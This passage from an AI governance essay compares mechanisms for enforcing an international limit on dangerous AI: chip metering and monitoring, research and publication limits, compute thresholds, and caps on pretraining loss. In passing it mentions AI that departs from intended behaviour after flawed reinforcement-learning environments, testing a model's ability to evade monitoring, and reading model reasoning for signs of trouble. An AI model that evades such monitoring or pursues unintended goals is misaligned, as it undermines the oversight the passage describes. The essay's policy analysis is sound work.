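Instead of counting chips from outside, governments could require chips to report what they do, or to stop working without a licence. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined 20 such mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that at least a working prototype exists, and "near-term" that only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that it is only a concept. These are the ratings for monitoring:

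| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Leave out privately owned chips |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Currently deployable if the provider cooperates, otherwise near-term | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can go to several providers |
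| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for AI in particular | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| A meter on the chip that counts operations | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

The ratings are encouraging for large data centres, but a small group with its own two servers would escape most of the deployable mechanisms. It has no cloud provider, and it draws only 20 kilowatts, about as much as twenty American homes. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. The recognition software identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten model designs, but those ten would not include a new kind of AI. Even with 95% accuracy, if one small site in a thousand were training something forbidden, inspectors would get about fifty false alarms for every real case.

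A meter on every chip would cover the chips a small group uses. One proposed design spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which deducts from an allowance as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100 in total. A second design seals a single guard processor in an enclosure with the chip, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest design would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers built those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

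The main objection to the meters is how long they would take. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in all. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the gap between sixteen H100s and Grok 4 will close before then. At 3× a year, the meters might arrive just in time or slightly too late. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, though retrofitting works only for chips that inspectors already know about.

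A meter also counts operations but doesn't measure what they achieve. If a group's method needed only five weeks on sixteen chips, its meters would record no more operations than those of a hospital that used sixteen of the same chips every day. Governments could cut the allowance to, say, two days of work, after which an owner would have to explain what the chips were for. But then every laboratory and small firm with an AI chip would need a licence, which the sixteen-chip limit was meant to avoid.

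Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. He thinks they only need to reveal tampering, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do, not prevent it. That is a sensible standard for declared facilities, which inspectors visit, but tampering would go unnoticed at a hidden site that nobody inspects.

### Restricting research and publication

Research limits are the only option that could prevent a discovery instead of containing it, but they are also the hardest to define. The draft's list of methods behind frontier models includes architectures, optimisers, training algorithms and the selection of training text. A narrower list would miss a lot, since better training text accounted for more of the efficiency gain than better recipes in Patel and Han's experiments. But this list also covers work that people do for search engines, translation and medicine.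 The drafters want to restrict only work on general-purpose AI, so officials would often have to judge what a technique was for.

They also saw that a ban on machine learning alone might drive researchers toward other kinds of AI, so they defined AI broadly and would extend the restrictions to any new approach that looked likely to lead to superintelligence. On Byrnes's view, this would come too late, because the decisive work would look obscure and harmless until near the end. To stop that work earlier, governments would have to restrict a part of neuroscience based on a guess.

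Checking up on tens of thousands of people is feasible. Fifty inspectors, each holding two interviews a day for 200 days a year, could see 20,000 researchers annually. But the estimate counts people who can contribute to AI as it is now done. One person may be enough to find a compact insight, and that person may never have worked for an AI company. Unpaid contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have already found a method that large developers adopted. The cap on chips would not reliably prevent such discoveries either, since by Barnett's estimate about half of past innovations could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s.

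Restricting research would harm science, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They cite nuclear research, where the United States has long restricted what scientists may publish. But a bomb also requires materials that are hard to produce, whereas someone with a leaked method that runs on sixteen chips could buy everything else they needed in shops.

Governments could restrict publication but leave the research alone. Lifland's other example of a deal, known as Plan A, would do nearly the opposite. As backslashN describes it, Plan A would let developers publish their methods, on the reasoning that this is safe if inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to use them. Publication would also show inspectors how far methods had come. Which approach works better depends on how much hardware a dangerous method needs. If it needs a large cluster, publication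 is mostly harmless and helps keep the limits up to date. If it needs only two servers, anyone who has them could use the published method. Secrecy would then slow the spread, but it wouldn't hinder a discoverer who never intended to publish.

### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

All these options treat training compute as a sign of danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is disputed and cite work on both sides. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk, because their relationship is uncertain and keeps changing. Small recent models outperform much larger old ones, and a specialised model can be risky at any size. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, used less training compute than the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

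Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most of the laws governments were then preparing assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs. At the same time, companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two governance researchers, defended compute thresholds the same year that Hooker criticized them. They see compute as a first filter. A regulator can estimate it at little cost before training begins, then examine the few models above the threshold with better tests. It doesn't matter much if the filter catches some harmless models, because the tests will clear them.

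This is a good defence of the European threshold but a weaker one of a treaty. A filter can also miss dangerous models, and a model that stays below the threshold gets no further test. Under the European rules, the developer of such a model avoids some extra duties, but if a small group builds a superintelligence below a treaty's limit, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

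### Limiting results instead of compute

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that frontier companies agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

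A cap on loss automatically accounts for better methods. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a cap on compute lets it train a stronger model, but a cap on loss does not. Mowshowitz quotes a reaction from METR that loss is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because efficiency gains have contributed so much to recent progress.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, a company would cross that range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old pace. Companies would have to agree on the limit, and on how to measure it, well before they reached it.

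Published training losses are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that the figures are losses per token, and Anthropic cuts each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 910, and another's splits it into 1,700 tokens with an average of 0.55, for a total of 935. The second model looks much better per token but is slightly worse at predicting the passage. Comparing total losses on the same text removes this distortion, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily prepare a shared collection of text for this.

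Kaplan answered for Anthropic in December by publishing the company's loss curve and welcoming the idea of shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, the first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

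Kaplan also thinks companies could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in the test text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

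His remaining objection is that a cap would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models this way in thousands of environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. The shift could also help a small group, which could apply leaked reinforcement learning methods to an open-weight model.

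In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose pretraining was equally good. Their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

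Larsen and colleagues raise the objection that companies under a cap would still have a reason to look for better training methods, and would accumulate ones they weren't allowed to use. If the cap ended or somebody broke it, progress could quickly return to something close to its old trend. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen, which would give a small group the savings it needed to build the superintelligence the pause was meant to hold back. They still favour the proposal because they value even a temporary delay, but they would add limits on research into pretraining methods.

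Another proposal from the same organisation, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would slow the search directly. It would have auditors verify how each company divides its computing, and would cap the share used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI research by a year. The freed chips would serve customers or safety research, so a company could quickly return them to capability research if the agreement broke down.

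Kaplan would combine loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This would answer much of Hooker's complaint, since the combination measures danger more directly than compute does. But testers need access to the model, and a group that hides two servers will not provide it. A brain-like AI that doesn't learn from text might also have no pretraining loss to report.

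### Matching the options to the views

| Option | If one compact insight is enough | If capability needs scale | If steady gains are the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of sixteen chips | Fails | Works if "scale" means well over 2×10^23 FLOP | Works for a few years |
| Lowering the limits | Comes too late, since a secret discovery gives no signal to follow | Hardly needed | Works until the limit reaches ordinary computers |
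| Meters on chips | Work only with tiny allowances on every chip | Work well in large data centres | Help if they arrive before the gap closes |
| Limits on research | Delay the discovery, but one person can defeat them | Useful mainly against leaks and cheating | Work best here, while people still do most of the research |
| Limits on publication | Slow the spread, not the discoverer | Mostly unnecessary | Slow the small improvements that groups copy |
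| Limits on measured results | Miss a group that hides | Work among companies that accept audits | Allow for better methods, but unused ones pile up |

The MIRI draft works best against steady algorithmic gains, because its limits on chips and research support each other. Limiting research slows the arrival of new methods, which keeps the hardware limit effective for longer, and having fewer unmonitored chips makes forbidden research harder to test. The same two measures can only delay a compact insight, and the length of the delay depends on how many people are looking for it and how close they already are.
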